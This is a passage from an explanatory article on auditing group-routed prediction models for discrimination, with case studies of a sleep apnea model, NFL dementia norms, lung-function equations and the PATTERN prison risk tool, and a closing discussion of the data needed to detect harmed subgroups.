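To tell whether Beth's rejection was a mistake, an auditor needs to know how people like her perform, which the label-swap test doesn't measure. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) turns rationality and envy-freeness, the two conditions from the previous section, into an audit that requires training only one extra model.

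The auditor fits a pooled model to the same training records without the group label, then runs both systems on people who were not in the training data and whose outcomes the auditor knows, and counts each group's errors. If a group does worse under the system that uses its label than under the pooled model, its members have given up personal information and received less accurate predictions. The auditor then scores each group under every other group's label, which is a label-swap test with known outcomes. With six groups, this makes 6 comparisons with the pooled model and 30 between groups, so each needs a stricter threshold, as in the tree procedure.

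The researchers tried the comparison on a model that screens for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. This was a single model that used sex and age band as inputs, but the audit works the same way for separate models.

| Group | People | Error without sex and age | Error with sex and age | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | 11.3 |
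| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | −2.8 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | 1.2 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | 0.2 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | −2.6 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | 2.8 |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | 1.0 |

Using sex and age made predictions more accurate on average but less accurate for men under 30 and women over 60. These error rates come from the training data, and the difference for women over 60 is about three extra mistakes, but Suriyakumar and colleagues report that predictions for both groups were also worse on test data. Once someone finds the problem, the developer can easily fix it by giving those groups the pooled model's predictions.

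In hiring, the comparison is incomplete, and more careful statistics won't fix that, because the warehouse knows how well people performed only if it hired them. If the women's formula rejects everyone like Beth, next year's records will contain no one like her, and the formula will look accurate on the women it accepted. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a manager feels threatened by very capable women and hires women only if they interviewed badly. Records of the women he hired will understate how well female applicants would have done, and both the women's formula and the pooled model will learn from those records.

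### When there is no label to change

A group-blind model always passes a label-swap test, so an auditor has to change proxies instead, as the résumé researchers did when they varied languages and hobbies. People can disagree about which proxies to change. If replacing netball with football raises an applicant's score, the company can reply that it values teamwork in football clubs and does not care about the applicant's sex.

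Harned and Wallach (2020), in *Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines*, describe this as a difference in the kind of evidence available. If race is an input, anyone with access to the model's internals can point to it as direct evidence that the system uses race. If the model has only proxies, a claimant needs circumstantial evidence, and the effect of race is harder to isolate because it is spread over many inputs. They give the example of Xerox, which bought software to predict which recruits would stay in the job. The distance from an applicant's home to the office was one of the best predictors, but where people live is often correlated with race, so Xerox had to withhold the distance from the software, which it could do only after somebody noticed the link.

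A router also leaves better records. A company that sends people to different formulas by sex must know everyone's sex, so an auditor can immediately sort the results by sex. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, describe a lawsuit over race and insurance prices in which Allstate kept no record of its policyholders' race, so nobody could notify the people who might have had a claim. Investigators in such cases often estimate race from surnames and addresses, which adds uncertainty to every later calculation. But a router helps only with the attribute it uses, so the warehouse's records on race would be no better than Allstate's.

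### Using the group only in training

Some developers try to avoid choosing between an open label and a blind model by using the group only in training, like the method that ended up favoring long hair in the artificial hiring record. Lipton and colleagues, who ran that experiment, also proved that when the other inputs completely reveal the group, such a method can make exactly the same decisions as an open router. Suppose the warehouse's form has no box for sex but asks for a title, and every woman writes "Ms" and every man "Mr". A single model can then apply the women's formula to everyone with "Ms" and the men's to everyone with "Mr", and still pass a label-swap test.

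Such a complete match is rare, and inputs usually reveal the group only partly, as hair length did. Lipton and colleagues tested this case with about 9,000 real applications to a master's program in computer science at a large US university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so they created artificial discrimination by changing a quarter of the admitted women to rejected. They then trained an ordinary model without gender and a second one with a method that used gender only in training.

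The other information on the forms was a poor guide to gender, but it was enough to change who got in. A model trained to guess gender from it scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of five women whose country, interests and other details resembled those of the male applicants. Many of the people it newly admitted were men who resembled the women. A swap test would have found nothing, because changing the gender of any of those five women would not have changed her score. The researchers could identify these women only by comparing the two models' decisions on the same people, which requires the training data.

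An open rule did at least as well by the company's own measures. Under the ordinary model, women's admission rate was 71.4% of men's. The method raised this to 77.6% and could go no higher. Separate cutoffs for men and women reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and almost 100% while losing less than one point of accuracy. They also leave the ranking of applicants within each sex unchanged. These results come from one training method and from discrimination that the researchers added, but the proof that well-chosen cutoffs are at least as accurate applies to any method of this type.

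The researchers also point out that these methods give developers a reason to collect inputs that reveal the group, even if those inputs don't predict the outcome. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that a model like the one for admissions can equalize the rates by favoring applicants to fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants to machine learning. This would put women who enter fields dominated by men at a disadvantage, an incentive that could deepen the imbalance the method was supposed to correct.

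Harned and Wallach defend training-only methods. They argue that every applicant faces the same model, and that using race in training resembles collecting data on race to check hiring, which employers already do. Their argument concerns whether the method is lawful, which a later section covers. For detecting disparate treatment, the method has the same drawback as any other blind model.

### Is software easier to question than a manager?

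Kleinberg and colleagues make the broadest case that algorithms can help prove discrimination. They compare software with human decision-makers, who may lie about their reasons or not know them. If a firm has hired 10 people for a job in five years and 20 qualifications might plausibly have mattered, nobody can find two applicants who differ only in sex. A manager also can't say reliably what he would have done if a rejected woman had been a man. With software, an auditor can change the applicant's recorded sex and run the program again.

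Their argument depends on separating the screener, an algorithm that scores applicants, from the trainer, an algorithm that builds the screener from past records. Once people have chosen the outcome to predict, the inputs and the training records, the trainer builds the screener more or less mechanically. Discrimination must therefore enter through those choices or through a badly fitted model, and an auditor can examine each of them. For example, an employer of data-entry staff might train its software to predict hours at work rather than the amount of data entered, which could disadvantage women with more responsibilities at home. The choice is on record, so a court can ask why the employer made it.

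An outsider can also repeat the training with the same records, inputs and outcome. If the outsider's model predicts much better, the company has either been careless or deliberately weakened its model. This check is especially useful for a routed system, since a company could easily put less work into the formula for a smaller group. But retraining doesn't reveal bias in the records themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that deliberately hires the least productive minority applicants for a while to create a bad track record. Anyone who retrained on those records would get the same biased formula.

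They also defend giving a model the group label. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race, only a model that is given race as an input can learn that those students do better at college than their letters suggest, and correct for it.

None of this happens automatically, and Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. They want the law to require companies to store the training data, the algorithms and records of how they built them. The table lists what each test needs.

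| Test | What the auditor needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Label swap | Permission or a way to submit records and see the results | Whether the difference harms anyone |
| Comparing weights and cutoffs | The formulas themselves | Causes, and nearly everything if the submodels are neural networks |
| Comparison with a pooled model | Training records, plus separate records with outcomes and group labels | Errors about people whose outcomes nobody recorded |
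| Retraining by an outsider | Training records, the list of inputs and the outcome the company chose | Bias already in the records |
| Checking the routing log | A log of which version of which submodel scored each person, and when | Whether the submodels are any good |

Chien and colleagues studied 15 US enforcement actions and found that investigators rarely have all of this. Agencies can demand documents, but companies often hand over incomplete or inconsistent ones, because they kept poor records or are withholding something. Harned and Wallach add that courts have let developers protect the workings of their software as trade secrets, even when the stakes were high. In some of the cases that Chien and colleagues studied, the people affected did not know that an algorithm was involved, so they could not contest its rules.

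Even when a company cooperates, an auditor may be unable to test the version of the model that made a decision. Suppose the warehouse rejects Beth in March and refits the women's formula in August, so that it now gives 3.5 points per year and 0.7 per test mark. An auditor who enters her details in September gets a score of 63, an interview under either label, and no sign that anything went wrong. Investigators sometimes have to reconstruct an earlier model from fragments of code and logs. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that their approach doesn't yet suit systems that retrain constantly, such as online advertising, because companies may not store enough information to recover a past version.

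With enough access, investigators can learn the reasons for individual decisions. When customers complained that the Apple Card gave women less credit, New York's financial regulator investigated at length and found no unlawful discrimination. The bank that issued the card could name the factors behind every decision customers had complained about. Few employers could do the same for a hiring manager's decisions.

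### Race norms in the NFL concussion settlement

Retired American football players who develop dementia can claim money from the National Football League (NFL) under a settlement approved in 2015. To qualify, they take cognitive tests, and until 2021 the scoring adjusted their results for race. Neurologists have long compared patients with a norm, the score expected from people of similar age, education and sometimes race. Suppose the expected score on a test is 50 for white men and 45 for Black men, the standard deviation is 10, and a player qualifies if he scores at least 1.5 standard deviations below the norm. A white man who scores 35 qualifies, but a Black man with the same score doesn't, because he is only one standard deviation below his norm.

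Race worked as a router here, selecting the norm that applied to each player. About 60% of living NFL retirees are Black. Anyone who looked up one score under both norms would have seen the difference. The adjustment still went unnoticed for several years, until lawyers for two former Pittsburgh Steelers, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued the league in 2020, according to WHYY's *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests* (2022). Chris Seeger, the lawyer who negotiated the settlement for the players, apologized for initially failing to see the extent of the bias.

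The league agreed to race-blind scoring in 2021, and the claims administrator rescored the tests of 646 Black men. Nearly half now qualified for awards. Sixty-one had early to moderate dementia, with awards averaging more than $600,000, and nearly 250 had a milder form that entitled them to up to $35,000 in testing and treatment. The administrator had started with the men most likely to benefit, so the proportion would probably be lower among the thousands of others who could ask for a new score.

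The repair was unusually precise because the rule was explicit. Only the norm had to change, so the administrator could identify the men who had been denied an award because of it. If a blind formula had penalized Black players through proxies such as their neighborhoods, there would have been no second norm to apply. But the rule was just as explicit in the years when these men were being denied awards, and it took a lawsuit to get them rescored.

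### Race in lung-function equations

Doctors test lung function by measuring how much air a patient can blow out and comparing it with the value expected for a healthy non-smoker of the same age, sex and height. For a long time they often also used race. Suppose a man can blow out 2.8 liters of air in one second. If the expected value is 4 liters, he is at 70%, which counts as low. If the equation for his race puts the expected value at 3.4 liters, he is at 82%, which counts as normal.

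Race was a published input to the lung function equations that the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international group, issued in 2012, so nobody had to discover the rule. Beyond diagnosis, the results often determine whether people can get disability benefits or workers' compensation, according to Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Lung Function Assessments*. In 2021, the main American and European professional societies for lung medicine said that fixed adjustments for race were inappropriate, and the initiative published race-neutral equations the following year. Researchers did not have a comprehensive estimate of how many Americans the change could affect until 2024.

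| What depends on the lung test | Americans whose classification may change |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis of impaired breathing | 12.5 million |
| Medical impairment rating | 8.16 million |
| Eligibility to work as a firefighter | 2.28 million |
| Severity grade for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 2.05 million |
| Military disability pay | 413,000 |

A label-swap test can establish only how widely the two sets of lung-function equations differ. Whether the difference harms anyone depends on how the result is used. Under the race-neutral equations, Black veterans would receive about $1.1 billion more a year in disability pay, and white veterans about $0.5 billion less. But the same change would disqualify 754,000 Black adults from firefighting and make 1.27 million white adults eligible. These figures are projections from national survey data, and the firefighting figures include many people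 who would never apply for the job. Surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend lung cancer surgery for Black patients, which could spare some of them dangerous complications and deny others a cure.

Comparing accuracy would not have alerted an auditor either. The race-based and race-neutral equations rank people by their risk of symptoms, hospital admission and death about equally well, differing by at most 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The choice between them still shifts billions of dollars and changes millions of diagnoses, but the differences appear only at the cutoffs that doctors and agencies use. At the usual cutoff, the race-neutral equations catch more Black patients who are ill and also give more false alarms.

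The norms themselves may also be flawed, because the developers based them on people who seemed healthy, and some of those people may have had undetected lung damage. If such damage was more common among Black participants, the race-specific equations treated it as normal for Black people. Nobody yet knows how many of the new findings of impairment are real disease. Swapping the race label on the old results can't settle that, because it doesn't show which patients later became ill.

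## How can routing by one attribute hide harm to people in several groups?

A system that routes by sex can have a low error rate for women overall but a high one for Black women. An auditor who compares only women with men can miss this even after running every test in the previous section.

### Equal averages over unequal groups

Suppose the warehouse's software has screened 2,000 applicants, using one formula for women and another for men, and an auditor has found out how well each applicant would have done the job. The table counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections together.

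| | White | Black | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 of 800 (10%) | 45 of 200 (22.5%) | 125 of 1,000 (12.5%) |
| Men | 120 of 800 (15%) | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 125 of 1,000 (12.5%) |
| Both sexes | 200 of 1,600 (12.5%) | 50 of 400 (12.5%) | 250 of 2,000 (12.5%) |

The software's error rate is 12.5% for women, men, white applicants and Black applicants. A company that published one report on sex and another on race could truthfully claim equal error rates in both. But the error rate for Black women is more than 20%, nine times the rate for Black men.

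A model that looks equal on each attribute taken alone but is unequal on their intersections shows a pattern called fairness gerrymandering. Michael Kearns and colleagues used the term in the title of a 2018 paper on auditing subgroups. In elections, a party gerrymanders by drawing district boundaries to its own advantage, but in a prediction model the pattern can arise without anyone intending it.

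Only a few errors have to shift between groups to produce the table above. If the software were wrong equally often in all four groups, it would misjudge 100 white women, 25 Black women, 100 white men and 25 Black men. Moving 20 errors from white women to Black women, and 20 from Black men to white men, gives the numbers in the table without changing the totals for women, men, white applicants or Black applicants. Each shift of 20 errors changes the error rate by 2.5 percentage points in a white group and by 10 in a Black group, because the white groups are four times as large.

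The table does not show whether routing caused the problem. To find out, the auditor needs to know how a pooled model would have done for the same women.

| Group | Errors with the women's formula | Errors with a pooled model | Effect of routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 white women | 80 (10%) | 112 (14%) | 32 fewer errors |
| 200 Black women | 45 (22.5%) | 32 (16%) | 13 more errors |
| All 1,000 women | 125 (12.5%) | 144 (14.4%) | 19 fewer errors |

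Women as a whole do better with their own formula, so the system satisfies rationality for women, even though it helps white women and harms Black women.

This could happen if the women's formula mostly describes white women, who are 80% of the women in the records. Suppose experience matters more for Black women, and the best formula for them gives 4 points per year and 0.6 per test mark. The pooled model (5 and 0.5) is then closer to it than the women's formula (2 and 0.8), because the men's records increase the weight the pooled model gives to experience. If Beth is Black, the best formula gives her 64, which is enough for an interview. The pooled model also gives her an interview, but the women's formula rejects her.

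The company could fix this by using the pooled model for Black women. Its errors about them would fall from 45 to 32, and nobody else's results would change. But the two published reports would then look worse because they would show unequal error rates, with 9.3% for Black applicants against 12.5% for white applicants, and 11.2% for women against 12.5% for men. Anyone judging the company by those reports would prefer the version that makes 13 more mistakes about Black women. The fix also requires the software to have each applicant's race when it scores her, which raises legal questions that later sections cover.

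A pooled model could produce the first table too, so an auditor can't conclude from it alone that the router is at fault. But routing by sex adds a risk, because the largest group of women has the most influence on the formula that scores all women.

### A sleep apnea model that improves every average

Something similar happened with the sleep apnea model in the previous section. Using sex and age band made it more accurate overall but less accurate for women over 60 and men under 30. If we add up the figures from Suriyakumar and colleagues by sex alone, and then by age alone, we can see how easily a hospital could have missed this.

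| Group | Error without sex and age | Error with sex and age |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 28.2% | 27.0% |
| All men | 14.8% | 14.2% |
| Everyone under 30 | 30.9% | 26.7% |
| Everyone 30 to 60 | 21.4% | 20.8% |
| Everyone over 60 | 14.4% | 13.7% |

Both sexes and all three age bands improved overall. The figure for people over 60 does not show the loss for women in that band because the men gained slightly more than the women lost, and there were more men.

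The researchers trace such losses to ordinary modeling choices. The apnea model used one-hot encoding, which creates a separate yes-or-no input for each attribute. A simple model with these inputs adds a fixed number of points for being a woman and another for being young, so it can't adjust for an effect specific to young women.

They illustrate this with 101 invented patients. All 25 young men and all 25 older women have a disease, and none of the 24 young women or 27 older men do. A model without sex and age can't tell these patients apart, so it predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 errors. With sex and age, the best model gives enough points for being young to flag the young men, and enough for being a woman to flag the older women. Young women get both sets of points, so the model wrongly flags all 24 of them. Total errors fall from 50 to 24, but the model without sex and age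 was right about every young woman.

Choosing between finished models can have a similar effect. In another of their examples, a model can use only one of two inputs, such as two competing medical tests. With the first, it makes 20 errors about group A and 5 about group B. With the second, it makes 10 about group A and 20 about group B. A developer who wants the fewest total errors picks the first, which makes 25 instead of 30. Group A would have had 20 errors even without giving its label, so its members disclosed their group for no benefit.

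Suriyakumar and colleagues proved that no group loses on the training records if the model fits every intersectional group as well as a model aimed only at that group. Using a separate model for each intersectional group meets this condition, but using one for each sex may not, because the women's model may fit Black women less well than their own model would.

### Six clinical datasets

To see how often groups do worse in practice, the researchers used six medical datasets and included the group in three ways: one-hot encoding, a single label for each combination (such as "woman over 60"), and a separate model trained on each combination's records. They tried each method with logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which gave nine models per dataset, and tested them on the fifth of the records held out from training.

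In four of the six datasets, adding group labels to a logistic regression model with one-hot encoding, which they call the standard way to build a clinical model, significantly raised the error rate for at least one group. In five of the six, at least one group did worse with the labels when they measured how well the models ranked patients, or how well the predicted probabilities matched what happened.

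The table shows the results for the other two methods with logistic regression. Each figure is the reduction in error rate, in percentage points, compared with a model without the group labels, so a negative number means a higher error rate.

| Dataset | People | Groups | Combined labels: worst-off group | Separate models: everyone | Separate models: best-off group | Separate models: worst-off group |
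|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 1,152 | 6 | −7.8 | 7.0 | 21.7 | −7.8 |
| Cardiac patients, eICU database | 1,341 | 4 | −3.1 | −0.9 | 13.0 | −8.6 |
| Cardiac patients, MIMIC database | 5,289 | 4 | −0.1 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Heart disease | 181 | 4 | −9.9 | 2.6 | 10.6 | −8.4 |
| Patient deaths, MIMIC database | 25,366 | 6 | −0.4 | 3.2 | 20.8 | −0.6 |
| Intensive care, grouped by HIV status and age | 7,797 | 4 | −12.2 | 0.4 | 3.5 | −23.3 |

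Separate models improved average performance in five of the six datasets, sometimes by a lot. In four of the six, they also left some group at least 7.8 points worse off than a model given no demographic information would have. The largest loss was in the intensive care data, where one group's error rate rose by 23.3 points while average performance improved slightly.

In the MIMIC data on cardiac patients, one-hot encoding harmed some groups, and separate models eliminated all of that harm. In the eICU data, one-hot encoding harmed older men, and combined labels fixed that but harmed older women. The best method also changed with the type of model. For logistic regression, combined labels worked best on the eICU data and separate models worked best on the MIMIC deaths data, while for neural networks the reverse was true. No method avoided harm everywhere, and the researchers conclude that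 the only reliable approach is to check each group.

Some of these figures come from very few patients. The heart disease dataset left about 36 patients for testing, or nine per group on average. In a group of nine, one patient changes the error rate by 11 points, so the 8.4-point loss there could easily be due to chance. The MIMIC deaths data had about 5,000 test patients, and the worst loss under separate models was only 0.6 points. Part of the apparent harm in the smaller datasets may therefore be noise, though a hospital with 181 records would face the same uncertainty when choosing a model.

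### Giving each group its best model

The researchers looked most closely at 2,066 critically ill patients with kidney injury who were on continuous dialysis, about half of whom died in intensive care. They trained a logistic regression to predict who would die, with sex and race as one-hot inputs. They compared it with a model that used neither and with separate models for the six groups. The table again gives improvements in error rate, in points, over the model without sex and race.

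| Group | One model with sex and race | Separate model for the group | Most accurate choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 3.5 | 33.1 | Separate model |
| White women | 2.0 | 2.0 | Either |
| Other women | 6.6 | 9.1 | Separate model |
| Black men | −2.7 | 15.6 | Separate model |
| White men | 8.1 | 3.7 | One model with sex and race |
| Other men | −1.9 | 1.3 | Separate model |

Including race and sex improved predictions on average but made them worse for Black men and for men in the "other" category. Predictions for Black women improved by 3.5 points, but the model was still wrong about 55.5% of them, which is worse than a coin toss. A breakdown by sex alone would hide much of this, because it would average Black women with white women, whose error rate was 21.9%.

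A developer can use the model without labels for any group that routing harms, or give each group the most accurate of the three models. With the second option, Black men go from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 15.6, and Black women gain 33.1. This option still routes people, but by more attributes than sex alone, so here routing on more attributes prevented the harm.

These gains are probably too optimistic. The test set had about 410 patients, and Black women were probably a small share of them. If a developer picks the best of three models using the same records used to measure the gain, part of the gain will be luck.

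Suriyakumar and colleagues also use the case to question "race correction" in medicine, the practice of adjusting a patient's result for race. Men in the "other" category would have had an error rate 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race, so reporting truthfully made the model less accurate for them. Even when race improves a model's predictions, doctors may attribute a difference in health to race itself when its causes are social and could be changed. Suriyakumar and colleagues would include race only where there is evidence that it improves predictions, but they would still collect it and tell patients that it is used to check how well the model works for each group.

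### PATTERN, a prison risk tool split by sex

The US Federal Bureau of Prisons routes people to separate models by sex when deciding how quickly they can earn time toward early release. Under the First Step Act of 2018, eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programs, or 15 days if they are at minimum or low risk and their risk has stayed low. Over a year of steady participation, the higher rate gives them about 180 days instead of 120. The Bureau measures risk with the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, or PATTERN.

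PATTERN has four scorecards, two for men and two for women. In each pair, one scorecard is for general recidivism, which means any new arrest, except for minor traffic offenses, or return to federal custody within three years. The other is for violent recidivism, which means a new arrest for a violent offense. Each scorecard adds up points for age, criminal record, conduct in prison, education and completed programs, and the total puts the person in the minimum, low, medium or high risk category. If a person's two scorecards give different categories, the higher one counts.

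The scoring guide is public, so anyone can do a label-swap test on it. For example, the test could use a 28-year-old with a high school diploma, one completed prison program and eight criminal history points, the federal measure of a past record. This person has no drug problem, no violence or escapes on record and no misconduct in prison.

| | Men's scorecard | Women's scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Age 26 to 29 | 28 | 24 |
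| 7 to 9 criminal history points | 24 | 24 |
| High school diploma | −2 | −6 |
| No drug problem | −6 | −9 |
| One program completed | −3 | −2 |
| General recidivism score | 41 | 31 |
| Category | Medium (40 to 54) | Low (8 to 38) |

On the violent scorecards the man is at low risk and the woman at minimum risk, so his final category is medium and hers is low. Although their records are identical, she can earn the extra five days and he can't.

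The split by sex follows a real difference in outcomes. Of the 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019 whom reviewers studied, 46.8% of men and 31.4% of women had a new arrest or returned to federal custody within three years, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). Men and women in the same risk category also had similar recidivism rates, at 31% and 34% in the low category and 59% and 56% in the medium category. A review that compared only men and women would therefore find little to worry about.

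### What the review found by race within each sex

The rates below are calculated from the same review's counts of people in each category by race and sex, for the general scorecards over three years. Of the people with no new arrest or return to custody, the last column gives the share PATTERN had put in the medium or high category.

| Group | People | Recidivism, low category | Recidivism, medium category | False positive rate |
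|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 10,869 | 32% | 63% | 19% |
| Black men | 14,750 | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| Hispanic men | 7,514 | 31% | 58% | 23% |
| Native American men | 1,421 | 56% | 78% | 41% |
| White women | 2,112 | 38% | 59% | 11% |
| Black women | 1,237 | 28% | 46% | 13% |
| Hispanic women | 1,464 | 29% | 53% | 9% |
| Native American women | 248 | 52% | 76% | 11% |

Among women rated low risk, the recidivism rate can be 28% or 52%, depending on race. Their average of 34% is close to the men's rate, but it is inaccurate for both Black women and Native American women.

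The reviewers also compared people with the same score. Black women were 7.9 percentage points less likely than white women to have a new arrest or return to custody, and Black men were 6.6 points less likely than white men. The scorecards therefore overstate the risk of Black people relative to white people. They understate it for Native Americans, by 11.1 points for women and 12.5 for men. These gaps are better evidence of a fault than the false positive rates are. The false positive rates would differ between Black and white men anyway, because 50% of the Black men and 43% of the white men had a new arrest or return to custody.

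The violent scorecards err in the other direction for Black people. At the same score, Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men to have a new violent arrest, and Black women were 1.6 percentage points more likely than white women. The figures for women are weak because only 285 of the 5,157 women had such an arrest.

Comparing races without separating the sexes would have hidden that Black women had a lower rate of new arrest or return than white women. Overall, 48% of Black people and 42% of white people had a new arrest or return, but among women the rates were 26.6% for Black women and 34.2% for white women. Women are 8% of the Black people in the study, so the combined figure for Black people almost entirely reflects men. PATTERN nevertheless put a slightly larger share of Black women (21%) than white women (20%) in the two higher categories.

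These figures show that a scorecard can be about right for women on average but wrong for most groups of women. They don't prove that splitting PATTERN by sex harmed Black women, because the review does not compare the women's scorecard with a single tool for both sexes. A single tool might have been even worse for Black women if it gave them the higher scores that suit men.

### One tool for both sexes, or one that knows race?

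Using one scorecard for everyone would end the difference between the 28-year-old man and woman, but the published criticism of the split is narrower. Melissa Hamilton, a law professor and criminologist, objected in the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice's Continued Review* (2022) that the same category meant different recidivism rates for men and women. In the earlier releases she examined, women had the higher rate in the low, medium and high categories. She asked for higher cutoffs, a focus on serious crime and a rethink of the rule that the higher category counts, but not for a single scorecard. Among people released in 2019, women still had the higher rate in the low category, but men did in the medium and high categories.

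If men are more likely to be arrested again than women with the same record, a single scorecard would overstate women's risk or understate men's. Some women would lose credits and some men would gain them. Supporters of a single scorecard would have to accept this outcome or find inputs that account for the difference.

A published scorecard can also reveal harm to an intersectional group without any outcome data. Gerchick and Buskey (2022), in *Formal Statement of the American Civil Liberties Union*, pointed out that no man under 26 can reach the minimum category. A man that age starts with 35 points for his age and can subtract at most 22, which leaves him at 13, above the limit of 5. For men aged 26 to 29, the lowest possible score is one point over the limit. A woman under 26 can reach the minimum category, because her lowest possible score is 3 and her limit is 7. Young men lose little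 in credits, since the low category earns credits at the same rate, but the example shows how sex and age together can exclude people whom neither would exclude alone.

Gerchick and Buskey think the larger problem is that PATTERN predicts new arrests, which are a biased measure of crime because they depend on where police patrol and whom they stop. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, then Black people's true rate of reoffending is lower than the review assumes, and the general scorecards overstate their risk by more than 7.9 and 6.6 points. The same bias could explain why the violent scorecards appear to understate Black men's risk. The Bureau of Prisons has been working with the University of California, Berkeley on a measure based on convictions, but the reviewers could not tell when it would be ready. In another statement in the National Institute of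 Justice collection, however, Matthew DeMichele of the research institute RTI International praised PATTERN's accuracy and saw little evidence of significant bias in its predictions.

In *Criminal justice algorithms*, the philosophers Purves and Davis (2022) would add race to the tool. Stable housing, for example, might lower the risk of reoffending more for white people than for Black people, and a scorecard without race could not account for that. In *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, Purves and Davis (2023) describe using either a different cutoff or a separate "track" for each racial group. Adding separate tracks to PATTERN would create a router that uses both sex and race.

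They acknowledge that this might violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, fail to treat prisoners as individuals, or put some people in a worse position because of their race. Their main reply is that early release, unlike hiring or college admission, doesn't have a limited number of places. One person's credits don't reduce anyone else's, so the tool could become fairer to Black prisoners without hurting white ones.

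That reply overlooks Native Americans. The scorecards understate their risk, so a correction would raise their scores, and some of them would lose credits. Native American women in the low category had a recidivism rate of 52%, close to the 56% for all women in the medium category. Black men might not gain much either, because a correction would lower their general scores but raise their violent ones, and the higher of the two categories is the one that counts. Some tracks would also have almost no data. Of the 96 Asian women in the study, 16 had a new arrest or returned to custody, and only one of those arrests was for violence.

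### Gaps that became public because the law required it

Outsiders can argue about all of this because Congress made the Justice Department publish the figures. The First Step Act, as quoted in the Office of Justice Programs' *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, requires the Attorney General to "review, validate, and release publicly" the system every year. The reviews must cover racial and ethnic neutrality, and officials must reduce any disparities as far as possible. The Bureau records the race and sex of everyone it holds, so the reviewers could count Black women separately. The warehouse company has no similar table to publish, and neither does an insurer like Allstate, which kept no record of race.

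Publication has led to some repairs. After the first review found scoring errors, the Department rebuilt the tool and adopted the new version in 2022. That year it also raised the cutoffs on the general scorecards, which let more people qualify for extra credits. The racial gaps at the same score have persisted. Purves and Davis report that the general scorecards overstated Black men's risk by 2 to 3 points in the December 2021 review, and the 2024 figure is 6.6. For Black women, the National Institute of Justice puts the gap at 6.9 points for people released in 2018 and 7.9 for those released in 2019.

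The yearly reviews have also fallen behind. As of January 2026, the newest review of PATTERN on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page was from August 2024. Everyone in it had left prison before PATTERN came into use in January 2020, and the reviewers calculated their scores afterward from old records. No published review yet covers the men and women whose credits have depended on PATTERN. The Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office in September to manage the credits, but its statement does not mention PATTERN.

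## How much data does it take to find a harmed subgroup?

To show that a system harms a group, an auditor needs enough records about that group, and narrower groups have fewer records. The PATTERN review covered 40,293 people, but only 248 were Native American women. Splitting those 248 by age band, and then by whether they had finished high school, would soon leave groups of ten or twenty.

Each added yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. If the warehouse has 2,000 applicants, splitting them by sex gives two groups averaging 1,000 people. Adding race gives four groups averaging 500, adding whether the person is over 40 gives eight averaging 250, and adding disability gives 16 averaging 125. The rarest combinations have far fewer people. An auditor who wants false negative rates can count only the people who would have done well, which shrinks the groups further.

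Testing more groups also makes it more likely that one will look harmed by chance. Suppose the software is wrong about 12.5% of people in each of 16 groups. With 125 people tested per group, chance typically moves a group's measured error rate by about 3 percentage points, and the highest of the 16 rates will usually be around 18%. An auditor who finds a group at 18% can't tell from that figure whether the software harms the group or the rate is high by chance.

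### Eight billion records and 19 attributes

Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, worked out when an auditor can tell whether a model that uses group labels benefits every group. Their measure, the benefit of personalization, is the smallest gain in accuracy that any group gets over a pooled model. If it is zero or more, the system satisfies rationality for every group.

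One example uses sex, race and immigration status to help predict income from census records. Among 24,720 people set aside for the audit, adding these labels reduced the overall error rate from 19.5% to 19.3% but raised it for six of the eight groups. The largest increase was 2.8 points in a group of 667 nonwhite men, or about 19 extra mistakes. The error rate rose 1.2 points in a group of 248 nonwhite women, but that is only three extra mistakes and could easily be chance.

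An auditor must decide whether at least one group loses from the labels or every group gains at least some minimum amount, such as one percentage point. The auditor can err by approving a harmful system or by rejecting a good one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average the chances of these two mistakes, so tossing a coin gives an average of 50%. They prove a lower limit on this average for any possible test.

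With a minimum gain of one point, 19 yes-or-no attributes are too many for a reliable test, even if the auditor has a record for each of the world's 8 billion people. They divide the population into 524,288 groups of about 15,300 people. If only one group differs from the rest and nobody knows which, chance variation in the others can hide it, and for the hardest populations no test does much better than a coin toss. With 18 attributes, each group has twice as many people, and the theorem allows a fairly reliable test. With 50,000 records, a more usual number in medicine, the limit is three attributes.

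Monteiro Paes and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the number of people per group should exceed the number of groups. This rule ignores the size of the gain. For example, four groups of five people would satisfy it, but 20 records are too few to detect a one-point gain.

### A minimum size for each group

Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, tightened the limit and turned it into a minimum group size. For yes-or-no predictions and groups of equal size, each group needs at least this many people:

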